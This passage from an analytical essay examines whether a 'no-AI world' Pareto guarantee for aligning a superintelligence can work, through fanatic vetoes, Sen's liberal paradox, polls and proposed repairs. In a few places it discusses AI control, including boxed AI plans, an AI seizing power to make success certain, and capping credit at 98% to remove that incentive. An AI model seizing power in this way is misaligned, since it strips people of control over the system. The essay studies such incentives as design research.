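As w grows, the fanatic's bargaining power becomes a veto over anything that would benefit the heretics. Making more cakes still helps at any finite w. With 20 trillion new cakes and a w of 99, the heretics could get up to 200 billion. The commenter later pointed to this kind of abundance, noting that an AI might reach septillions of stars, but no number of cakes is enough for someone like Bob.

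The example also shows an exception to Dalrymple's claim that the guarantee rules out hurting heretics. Suppose the AI gives the fanatic and each heretic two cakes, and spreads 16 units of torture evenly over the heretics. Each heretic gains 2 units and loses about 1.8, while the fanatic is as well off as in the no-AI world. The guarantee permits this outcome because the heretics' cakes make up for the torture. The direct bargain would not choose it, but another rule for choosing among the permitted outcomes might.

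A second fanatic can block everything, however many cakes there are. In his earlier exchange with Dalrymple, Cederborg described Gregg and Jeff, who both want heretics punished but disagree about who the heretics are. At least one of them regards each person in the world as a heretic, and each regards the other as one. Suppose that Gregg would get G new cakes and Jeff would get J, and that each loses w units for every cake that goes to someone he considers a heretic. Even if nobody else gets a cake, the guarantee requires

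G ≥ wJ and J ≥ wG

Together these imply G ≥ w²G. If w is greater than 1, the only solution is G = J = 0. Nobody else can have a cake either, because Gregg or Jeff would object and the AI could not compensate him. A w of 1.01 is enough to block 20 trillion cakes. In this simple model, Gregg and Jeff each only have to dislike a heretic's gain slightly more than they like an equal gain of their own, although Cederborg says they must be extremely committed.

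Hostility of roughly this strength may not be very rare. The commenter cites survey results in which more than 20% of people said they would take a punch to make sure that someone they disliked took two. If they meant it, their w towards that person is at least a half. More than 16% said they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would sacrifice.

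The commenter also argued that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, which suggests that the gains from cooperation usually outweigh the hostility. But the guarantee requires every fanatic in the world to consent to every improvement in a heretic's life, whereas a heretic buying bread needs the consent of only one baker.

Cederborg illustrates this difference with Erik, an economist who calls his new policy a Pareto improvement. Someone objects that the policy would improve heretics' lives, which would be bad for people who want heretics to burn in hell. Erik would probably answer that economic policy isn't meant to satisfy such people. He can ignore them because they have little influence on economic policy, but under the no-AI guarantee they would count fully and each of them would have a veto.

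### Whether extrapolation would change Bob

The commenter's second reply was that an extrapolated Bob might no longer care about punishing Dave. People disagree about morality partly because they know different things and have had different experiences, and extrapolation would remove much of those differences. The word "heretic" might mean nothing to people who knew the truth about the universe. Bob's values might also turn out to be incoherent or, if there are moral truths, mistaken.

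This would probably deal with many fanatics. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred gives up his plan to kill Steve once he understands his own motives. Similarly, someone who wants heretics punished only because he believes a god commands it would no longer have a reason to want this if he learned that no such god exists.

Cederborg's Bob is harder to change because punishing heretics is one of his values and doesn't rest on a factual belief. If Bob learned that the true morality disagreed with him, he might need a new word for AI systems that conflict with his values, but he could go on opposing them just as strongly. Cederborg also expects Bob's conviction to be stable because it is a gut reaction to one kind of wrong and involves no reasoning that reflection could correct. This is less convincing, since many Americans of 1800 had gut reactions that few of their descendants share. New experiences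 probably changed more of those reactions than arguments did, and extrapolation might reproduce their effect.

Still, changing most people like Bob would not be enough. If each of the world's 8.3 billion people independently had a one in a billion chance of sharing Bob's view after extrapolation, we would expect about eight people to share it, and the chance that no one did would be about 1 in 4,000. If each person's chance were one in 100 billion, the chance that no one shared it would be 92%.

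The argument depends heavily on the word "independently". If a single discovery would change every fanatic's mind, either all of them would change or none would, and the size of the population would matter much less. Cederborg's appeal to large numbers is strongest if people hold such views for many unrelated reasons, as the contrast between Bob and Intef suggests they do.

Extrapolation could also create vetoes. A person who is now only uneasy about one group ruling another might conclude after years of reflection that no benefit could justify it. The commenter's replies are about people who would become more flexible, but better information and more careful thought can also make people less willing to compromise.

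Hiding the heretics from Bob would not satisfy him either. In a discussion of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg argues that fanatics who were made to forget that heretics exist would still object to an unethical AI deciding the fate of the world. They care about what the AI does, and an AI that kept them ignorant would still be neglecting what they see as its duty. Showing Bob a convincing simulation of Dave's punishment would fail for the same reason.

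Nobody yet has a procedure for extrapolating a person's preferences, so designers can't test any of this. They could choose a method because it makes people like Bob harmless, but then they would be deciding which preferences count.

### An AI that cannot punish anyone

The commenter suggested that the bargainers could create an AI that is unable to punish Dave. It would then have no duty to punish him, since we do not usually blame people for failing to do what they cannot do. The bargainers could also create many AI systems, each about as capable as a human, that would improve the world without any one of them determining its future.

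Cederborg replies that this only moves the failure to an earlier point. The AI that carried out the bargain could have punished Dave but chose to build a successor that couldn't. A prison guard who throws away his keys can't excuse himself by saying that he is unable to lock the cell. Similarly, an AI that fills the world with human-level systems has decided the world's fate.

The commenter had also considered an AI that makes the twenty cakes and then dismantles itself. That would not satisfy Bob if he cares about the whole course of history, because an unethical AI would still have controlled the world for a time.

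These replies are strongest when the AI decides everything, as in CEV. If Dalrymple's boxed AI drafts a one-year plan for supplying clean water, and governments decide whether to carry it out, Bob could reasonably think that humans are still in charge. But Dalrymple wanted the bargain for pivotal processes. A plan that stops everyone else from building a superintelligence comes much closer to determining the fate of the world, so Bob's objection might apply to it.

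### One commenter's estimates

At one point in the exchange, the commenter put the chance that people like Bob leave no possible Pareto improvement at 20%. They gave three reasons for thinking it unlikely, each with its own estimate:

- a 20% chance that beliefs like Bob's would not survive extrapolation;
- a 50% chance that some Pareto improvements are compatible with those beliefs, such as creating an AI that can't punish Dave;
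- an 80% chance that extrapolated people who knew everything would find some ingenious solution.

These estimates come from one commenter, who called them neither stable nor precise. They don't combine into the overall figure in any obvious way. If the three were independent and any one were enough, the chance that all would fail would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%.

Cederborg's answer to the third reason depends on the order of the steps in the procedure. The people's delegates bargain only over outcomes that have already passed the filter, so if none has passed, their ingenuity can't help. A cleverer AI would only confirm that the set was empty. If delegates could use clever tricks to add outcomes to the set, the fanatics' delegates could use them too, and might add ways of punishing heretics.

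The commenter later changed their mind about the 20%, after realising that Dalrymple's baseline contains no superintelligence, so Bob could object to any outcome just because the AI exists. They restated Bob's argument in their own words, called it "100% correct", and began looking for a different baseline.

### Objections to advanced AI of any kind

Bob's veto empties the permitted set only together with Dave's. But one person who objects to advanced AI as such could empty it alone. Suppose Miriam wants human beings to run their own affairs, even if an AI would be perfectly safe and make everyone rich. She ranks every world with an advanced AI below the no-AI world, so the permitted set contains none of them.

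The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered US voters at the end of September 2026 and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The survey defined this for respondents as AI able to outdo people at almost any task, such as science, strategy and persuasion.

That month, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% said they would support temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently banning superintelligent programs, while 25% would oppose doing so.

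In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In an online survey of 2,064 US adults for Politico, 48% favoured pausing AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026).

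None of these polls shows how many people are like Miriam, because someone can oppose building a superintelligence now and still welcome a safe one. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over a superintelligent AI. The Sanders and Casar bill targets programs that could surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. People who object for reasons like these might change their minds if they learned that an AI was under control and would leave nobody worse off, and extrapolation is supposed to give them that kind of information.

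The wording matters in other ways too. A person can oppose *companies* building superintelligence but accept an international project. Data for Progress asked about a pause and a ban together, so some of the 68% may have cared mainly about the pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

A better question would be whether people would still prefer a world in which nobody had built an AI if that AI were certain to be safe and to leave everyone better off by their own standards. Even then, the answers would show only their present opinions, not what they would think after years of reflection.

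No ordinary poll could rule out a veto. Even if a pollster asked a random sample of 1,000 people worldwide this question and none objected, the true share of objectors could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 25 million people, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 2026 polls make it easy to believe that at least one unconditional objector exists, but the guarantee depends on what people would want after extrapolation, and the polls provide very little evidence about that.

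### What happens if nothing is permitted

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that for a large group of people, even an AI that does nothing makes things worse for someone. Bob, for example, would regard an AI that existed and never acted as neglecting its duty to punish heretics. Inaction is the natural default if every outcome with an active AI is outside the permitted set, but this argument rules it out too. Cederborg calls the proposal incoherent because it classes everything an AI could do, including nothing, as unacceptable. Designers would have to write a separate instruction for what the AI does when no outcome is permitted.

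If they tell the AI to stay idle, it makes no cakes, cures no diseases and does nothing about the dangers that would exist without it. In Dalrymple's proposal, if the bargain decided which plans could leave the box, the AI would likewise withhold all of them, including any that might prevent a catastrophe.

An idle AI also doesn't bring back the no-AI world. The people who built it still have the chips, the knowledge and their reasons for wanting an AI, and so do their competitors. The commenter expected the builders or another group to try something else soon, and a group that had just seen the guarantee produce a useless AI would have little reason to adopt that guarantee.

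The builders might instead loosen the guarantee until it permitted at least one outcome. Cederborg warns that the result could be very bad, because people who are almost impossible to win over would have the most influence over it. In the table of cakes, too, the fanatic's share rises from 2 to nearly 20 as he becomes more hostile. Outside this example, Cederborg expects the concessions to consist mainly of conditions that other people would have to live under.

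Miriam's veto could leave her worse off. Suppose she values the no-AI world at 100, a world with an AI that protects everyone at 60, and a world with an AI built by people who ignore her at 10. If the first AI stays idle and nobody builds another, she gets something close to the no-AI world, worth 100 to her. If p is the chance that someone builds the kind that ignores her, the idle AI is worth 100 − 90p to her on average. When p is above about 44%, this is less than 60, so she would be better off with the AI that her veto blocks. That AI would still fail the guarantee, because her 60 is less than the 100 she would have had if nobody had ever built an AI.

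## Ways to limit the veto and what each gives up

Miriam's veto leaves her worse off because she judges the AI against a world that is no longer available. Designers could change that baseline, or keep it and change which preferences count, what the AI measures, or how many people an outcome has to satisfy. They could also stop comparing outcomes with another world.

### Starting from the idle AI

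The commenter who accepted Cederborg's argument about Bob proposed a no-action baseline instead, in which the AI exists but does nothing. They reasoned that if building the AI was wrong, that wrong has already happened by the time the AI considers its options, and nothing it chooses can undo it. Bob could no longer reject an outcome just because the AI exists, since it exists in the baseline too. He would also have to consider what its builders or a rival group would try next if it stayed idle. The permitted set could never be empty, because doing nothing is the baseline itself and so can't be worse than the baseline for anyone.

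Cederborg answered with Bob2, who agrees with Bob about everything except idle AI systems. Bob2 doesn't regard something that never acts as a person, so he doesn't think an idle AI is in charge of anything. If the AI acts but doesn't punish Dave, Bob2 thinks an unethical AI is deciding the fate of the world, which he ranks below the baseline. Dave rejects any outcome in which the AI punishes him, so inaction is the only option left. Cederborg adds that Bob and Bob2 differ in their values, so learning more facts would not make them agree.

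The commenter found Bob2 much less convincing than Bob. One reason to agree is that if the AI stays idle and somebody else soon builds one that spares heretics, Bob2 will live under an AI he considers unethical whether or not he uses his veto. His veto is secure only if inaction would leave humans in charge.

A worse baseline does not always make agreement easier. Cederborg imagines a baseline in which the AI makes everyone feel as if they are on fire for as long as it can. Gregg and Jeff between them regard every person as a heretic, so relieving anyone's pain makes things worse by the standards of one or the other, and they would still block any improvement. Cederborg accepts that people like them must be much rarer than people like Bob, and that nobody would choose this baseline.

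The no-action baseline handles Miriam's case better, although she keeps her veto when inaction would probably keep AI out of the world. In the earlier example, she would now block the AI that protects everyone only if, with that AI left idle, the chance of somebody building one that ignored her were below about 44%.

But her guaranteed minimum also falls. If the chance of that worse AI is 90%, leaving this AI idle is worth only 19 to her, so the guarantee permits any outcome she values at 19 or more. Developers could lower the baseline on purpose by preparing to launch a more dangerous system if this one stays idle. This repair therefore restores the bargaining value of such threats, which the no-AI baseline removes.

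### Sen's liberal paradox

Under either baseline, people can block outcomes because they dislike how others live. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that such preferences can make personal freedom conflict with the Pareto principle. He writes that if you prefer pink walls to white ones, society should let you have them, even if most people would like to see them white.

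Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can always leave a best one to choose and also meet three conditions:

- *unrestricted domain*: the method works whatever preferences people have;
- the *Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does society;
- *minimal liberalism*: at least two people can each settle society's preference between at least one pair of outcomes, such as pink walls and white walls in their own home.

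*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of university slides with the same title as Sen's paper, weakens the third condition even further. Each of the two people needs to be able to settle only one pair, and only in one direction.

In Sen's example, two people, Prude and Lewd, have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it and his second is to read it himself. He thinks the book would be wasted if nobody read it.

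| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If Prude may decide whether he reads the book, society prefers nobody reading it to Prude reading it. If Lewd may decide for himself too, society prefers Lewd reading it to nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. As Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* explains, society's preferences are then circular.

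The no-AI guarantee filters outcomes rather than ranking them, but it runs into similar trouble. Suppose the book exists only because an AI wrote it, so nobody reads it in the no-AI world. Prude likes it best when nobody reads the book, so the guarantee forbids Lewd to read it in his own home. If Lewd would have been reading a copy without AI, the guarantee lets the AI take it from him and have Prude read it, because both men prefer that outcome. Neither result respects what each man would choose to read.

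Sen's problem also persists when people understand the world in different ways, as the billions of parties to this bargain would. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the problem can return even if each person describes the same events in their own terms, a diversity that some had hoped would reduce it.

*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* describes restricting the domain as a standard way to avoid the paradox, which means assuming that people don't have the combinations of preferences that cause it. Designers can't assume this about all of humanity, but they could instruct an AI to ignore some of the preferences it finds.

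### Ignoring preferences about other people

John Harsanyi's threat point gives an advantage to people who can hurt others, but his moral theory does not. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he judges societies by average utility, measured by each person's own preferences. He counts *true* preferences, those a person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. These resemble extrapolated volition. He then excludes clearly antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy and malice, because he thinks moral duties rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another.

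In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting external preferences of any kind, hostile or friendly. If a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, some people who never swim may favour the pool because they admire athletes. Counting their preferences gives swimmers extra weight, because their admirers' preferences count in addition to their own. Counting hostile preferences similarly gives less weight to people whom others despise. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng likewise argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, whether kind or malicious.

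Ignoring only malice might not remove Bob's veto. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* separates spite, envy and malice from the willingness to punish people who break social norms, and Bob sees himself as upholding a norm. Ignoring all external preferences would remove his veto, because his objection concerns how an AI treats Dave and who holds power.

The commenter suggested a narrower filter for preferences that treat another person's loss as a gain. People could still want Dave to stop cracking his knuckles, but the AI would ignore any wish for him to suffer. It could remove such wishes from the delegates who bargain on people's behalf, or disregard them only when deciding which outcomes to permit. If Gregg just enjoyed the sight of heretics burning, the AI could show him a simulation.

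Cederborg thinks sorting preferences by type will not work, and that designers could never list all the types that cause trouble. Bob objects to an unethical AI having power, so he would keep his veto even if the AI ignored every wish for Dave to suffer. People can also make harmful demands without mentioning suffering. Cederborg's George thinks it would be nice if heretics underwent a particular treatment, however they felt about it. He might also ask for them to be put in whatever situation would make him feel the most regret, a request that doesn't refer to what the heretics want. Intef and Ahmose, who have rival plans for the temple stones, want nothing from other people.

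Cederborg imagines an AI that ignores every preference that refers to the AI or to any human, along with any that is dangerous, hateful or hard to satisfy. Under its no-action baseline, a misaligned AI would eventually destroy the stones and kill everyone. Intef and Ahmose would each regard this as an accident, and each would rather lose the stones by accident than have them survive without going into the right temple. The AI has no grounds for ignoring these preferences, so together they still block every outcome.

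This example is less persuasive than the one about Bob. It works only if each man prefers a catastrophe that kills him to a temple of the wrong period, or if the AI also ignores his wish to stay alive because that wish refers to a human being. An AI that ignored people's wish to live would be dangerous even if no one disagreed about temples.

Ignoring all external preferences avoids most of these difficulties and keeps Ada's generosity from reducing her own share. If the AI ignored her concern for Ben, she would receive 495.5 of the 1,000 units instead of 1. But the AI would also ignore her concern for her grandchildren, animals and artificial people, so designers would need another way to protect them.

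### Giving people a say over preferences about them

Cederborg's own proposal depends on whom a preference is about. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he suggests that an AI should take account of a preference about Steve only if

1. it expresses concern for Steve's well-being, or
2. Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule would apply to everyone. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg uses an example to show how it differs from doing what a group wants. Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to turn him into someone who doesn't. They agree about everything else and all feel equally strongly, and nobody thinks the change would violate his rights. An AI that did what the group wanted would change Dave, but one that followed Cederborg's rule would leave him as he is, because he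 doesn't approve of the others' preference.

In the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, Cederborg explains why giving everyone this influence would not create contradictions. The influence is over which preferences the AI adopts, and it doesn't guarantee anyone a particular outcome. He considers it necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

Cederborg regards the original guarantee as trillions of separate constraints, many of them imposed by one person on another's life. Under his rule, Steve would have a say over those that refer only to Steve, and the AI would not have to satisfy them all. Bob's demand for Dave's punishment would go to Dave, who would refuse it. Whether Bob also lost his veto would depend on whether his objection to the AI, which he holds only because of how it treats Dave, counts as being about Dave. To discard that objection,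 designers would have to trace it to his reasons. The rule would not help with Intef and Ahmose, since the stones are not part of anybody else's life.

The exception for well-being could also admit some dangerous preferences. An inquisitor might want to hurt Steve because he believes pain will save Steve's soul. Better information could correct that belief, but it might not change the mind of someone who thinks suffering is in itself good for people.

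Applied strictly, the rule would also discard some reasonable wishes. Suppose a woman wants the man who murdered her brother to stay in prison. Her wish is about the murderer, doesn't express concern for his well-being and wouldn't get his approval. The AI could count her fear that he might attack her, but not her belief that he deserves his sentence.

### Measuring well-being

Dalrymple wants pivotal processes to come close to a Pareto improvement both by people's "own lights" and from "a depersonalized well-being perspective". Requiring every outcome to meet both standards would not remove any veto. The well-being standard can limit vetoes only if it replaces people's own judgement.

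This would have much the same effect as ignoring external preferences. Ng thinks it uncontroversial that welfare or informed preferences should override actual preferences where people's ignorance matters, as with adding fluoride to drinking water or banning hard drugs. But extrapolation is already supposed to remove ignorance. On Ng's account, the main remaining difference between what informed people want and what is good for them is their concern for others.

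Bob's hatred of an unethical AI would then matter only if it made his own life worse. A long and healthy life might outweigh his distress. If well-being consists only of experiences, the AI could also deceive him with a simulation of Dave's punishment.

Harsanyi objects to measuring people's good by their feelings. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend, not himself. Harsanyi defends *preference autonomy*, the principle that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for him. He also warns that people are easily misled when they imagine themselves in someone else's place. A person who hates seafood may misjudge how much a devoted fish eater enjoys fish. If an AI made a similar mistake about someone's well-being, that person could no longer block the outcome just by disagreeing.

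Counting only human well-being would exclude reasonable moral objections along with Bob's. Suppose an AI could make every human comfortable by creating artificial people who suffer. As things stand, a single human who found this intolerable could block it, but nobody could under this limit. Miriam also couldn't insist on human self-government if she would be happier without it.

### Accepting some losers

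Dalrymple's "as close as possible" standard no longer requires that nobody loses, but it needs a measure of closeness. Suppose an AI can choose among three plans, which would cause people these losses relative to the no-AI world:

| Plan | Losses | Number of losers | Total loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 4, 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Plan A has the fewest losers, plan B has the smallest maximum loss for any one person, and plan C has the smallest total loss. The last two measures require comparing losses between people, which Nash's rule avoids. They could also give Bob enormous influence, since by his own standards he loses more than almost anyone when the AI spares a heretic, and reducing the largest loss would mean trying to satisfy him.

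Designers could instead permit any outcome in which every loss is small. This would prevent vetoes by people with mild objections, but not by Bob. In the earlier example, living under an unethical AI lowered his utility by 2 units, while all the cakes in the world were worth less than 1 unit to him. Small losses can also build up if the guarantee resets with each new system. Someone who lost 1% of what she had under each of 100 successive systems would be left with about 37% of what she started with.

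A third possibility is to require a large majority. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that the best rule for making decisions together minimizes the sum of two costs. *External costs* are those that other people's decisions impose on a person. They fall as the required majority grows, and reach zero at unanimity because anyone can then block a decision that would hurt them. *Decision costs* are the time and effort spent reaching agreement. They rise steeply near unanimity, when each person can hold out for a better deal.

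Suppose, for example, that q is the share of people who must agree, external costs are 100(1 − q), and decision costs are 1/(1 − q).

| Share who must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 101 |

The total is lowest at 90%. If a bad decision could do a hundred times as much damage, external costs would be 10,000(1 − q) and the best rule would require 99%. An AI that decides the fate of the world could do far more damage than an ordinary law, which is a reason to stay close to unanimity.

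Decision costs would also be different, because delegates in a hypothetical bargain don't spend years negotiating and Bob isn't holding out for a better offer. The main drawback of unanimity here is that one person's objection can exclude good outcomes.

Majority rule is also more dangerous when an AI carries out the decision. Cederborg points out that in ordinary politics, a narrow majority that barely cares about persecuting a minority will not risk a civil war over it. With a powerful AI, the majority would run no such risk. Even a rule that required 99.9% of people to be at or above the baseline would put no limit on what the AI could do to the remaining 0.1%, about 8.3 million people, so it could torture all heretics if there were fewer than that. People who are outvoted need some other protection, because counting objectors doesn't distinguish those who want to hurt others from those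 who are about to be hurt.

### A minimum that requires no comparison

The most direct protection is an absolute minimum, such as enough food, health care and safety, that the AI would have to provide to everyone, whatever their lives would have been like without AI. Nobody would need to describe the no-AI world or assign probabilities to its histories. The minimum could also cover AI systems and people such as Dan, who would not exist in that world. Bob's views about heretics would not matter, because his minimum would depend only on his own life.

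A shortage of resources could still rule out every outcome, but a low enough minimum would avoid this. When Ada and Ben had only 70 units to share, the AI could not give each of them the 40 they would have had without AI. A minimum of 25 each would use 50 units and leave 20 to bargain over.

Dalrymple's plan includes a similar protection, separate from the bargain. He would specify the absence of a catastrophe and require the AI's plans to respect "the natural boundaries of humans". He wants this specification to be good enough to keep most people "physically and mentally intact", which is weaker than a guarantee for each person.

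He also admits that a catastrophe is hard to define. One commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* asked about AI propaganda that makes everyone effectively insane, and doubted that designers could specify this without first settling what people value or what counts as good reasoning. Another imagined tiny machines that take the world apart, record how it was and use the records in a complicated calculation. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on the moral value of the calculation. Forbidding all such cases could rule out a good future, but allowing them risks disaster.

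An AI that had to be certain of meeting the minimum would have a reason to take control of anything that might interfere, because more power almost always makes success more likely. Dalrymple suggests giving an AI no extra credit for raising the probability of success above a level such as 98%. The AI would then have no reason to seize power to remove the last 2% of risk, but people would have to live with that risk.

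Somebody also has to set the level. Harsanyi would ask which society a person would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in any position in it. He argues that a rational person would choose the one with the highest average utility:

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

This test might support only a low minimum. Suppose meeting a higher minimum would give one person in 1,000 an extra 500 units and leave each of the other 999 one unit worse off. The average would fall by about half a unit, so the higher minimum would fail Harsanyi's test. Rawls used a similar thought experiment to argue for a rule that puts the worst-off first. Harsanyi calls that rule highly irrational. Designers who want an absolute minimum would have to take a position on this dispute.

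The main drawback is that a minimum doesn't protect what people have above it. Ruth would have the equivalent of £35,000 a year if governments had halted AI development in 2026. A minimum of £20,000 would let an AI take £15,000 of that without compensating her. Designers could avoid this by combining the minimum with a no-AI guarantee that counts only people's preferences about their own lives. Ruth would then keep her claim to the full £35,000. Bob would lose his veto, as would someone who values his power over others more than anything an AI could offer, because that is an external preference. This combination seems better than any of the five repairs alone, though it would still override Miriam and bring back the problem of describing the no-AI world.

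### Three objectors

The table below shows how each repair would affect the vetoes of three people. Bob wants heretics punished, Miriam rejects all advanced AI, and Ruth would have £33,000 a year under the proposed outcome. All three have a veto under the original guarantee, although another £2,000 a year would satisfy Ruth. The fourth row uses the 99.9% rule, and the last uses a minimum of £20,000.

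| Repair | Bob | Miriam | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with an idle AI | Keeps his veto if he thinks like Bob2 and inaction would leave humans in charge | Keeps it unless inaction would probably lead to a worse AI | Loses it, because she would have only £30,000 if this system stayed off |
| Ignore external preferences | Loses it, but may keep it if the AI ignores only malice | Loses it, unless self-government counts as part of her own life | Keeps it |
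| Measure well-being | Loses it if other benefits outweigh his distress | Loses it if she would be happier with AI | Keeps it if the lost income makes her life worse overall |
| Accept some losers | Loses it unless millions of others would also be below the baseline | Loses it unless millions of others would also be below the baseline | Loses it unless millions of others would also be below the baseline |
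| Set an absolute minimum | Loses it | Loses it | Loses it, and could end up with £20,000 |
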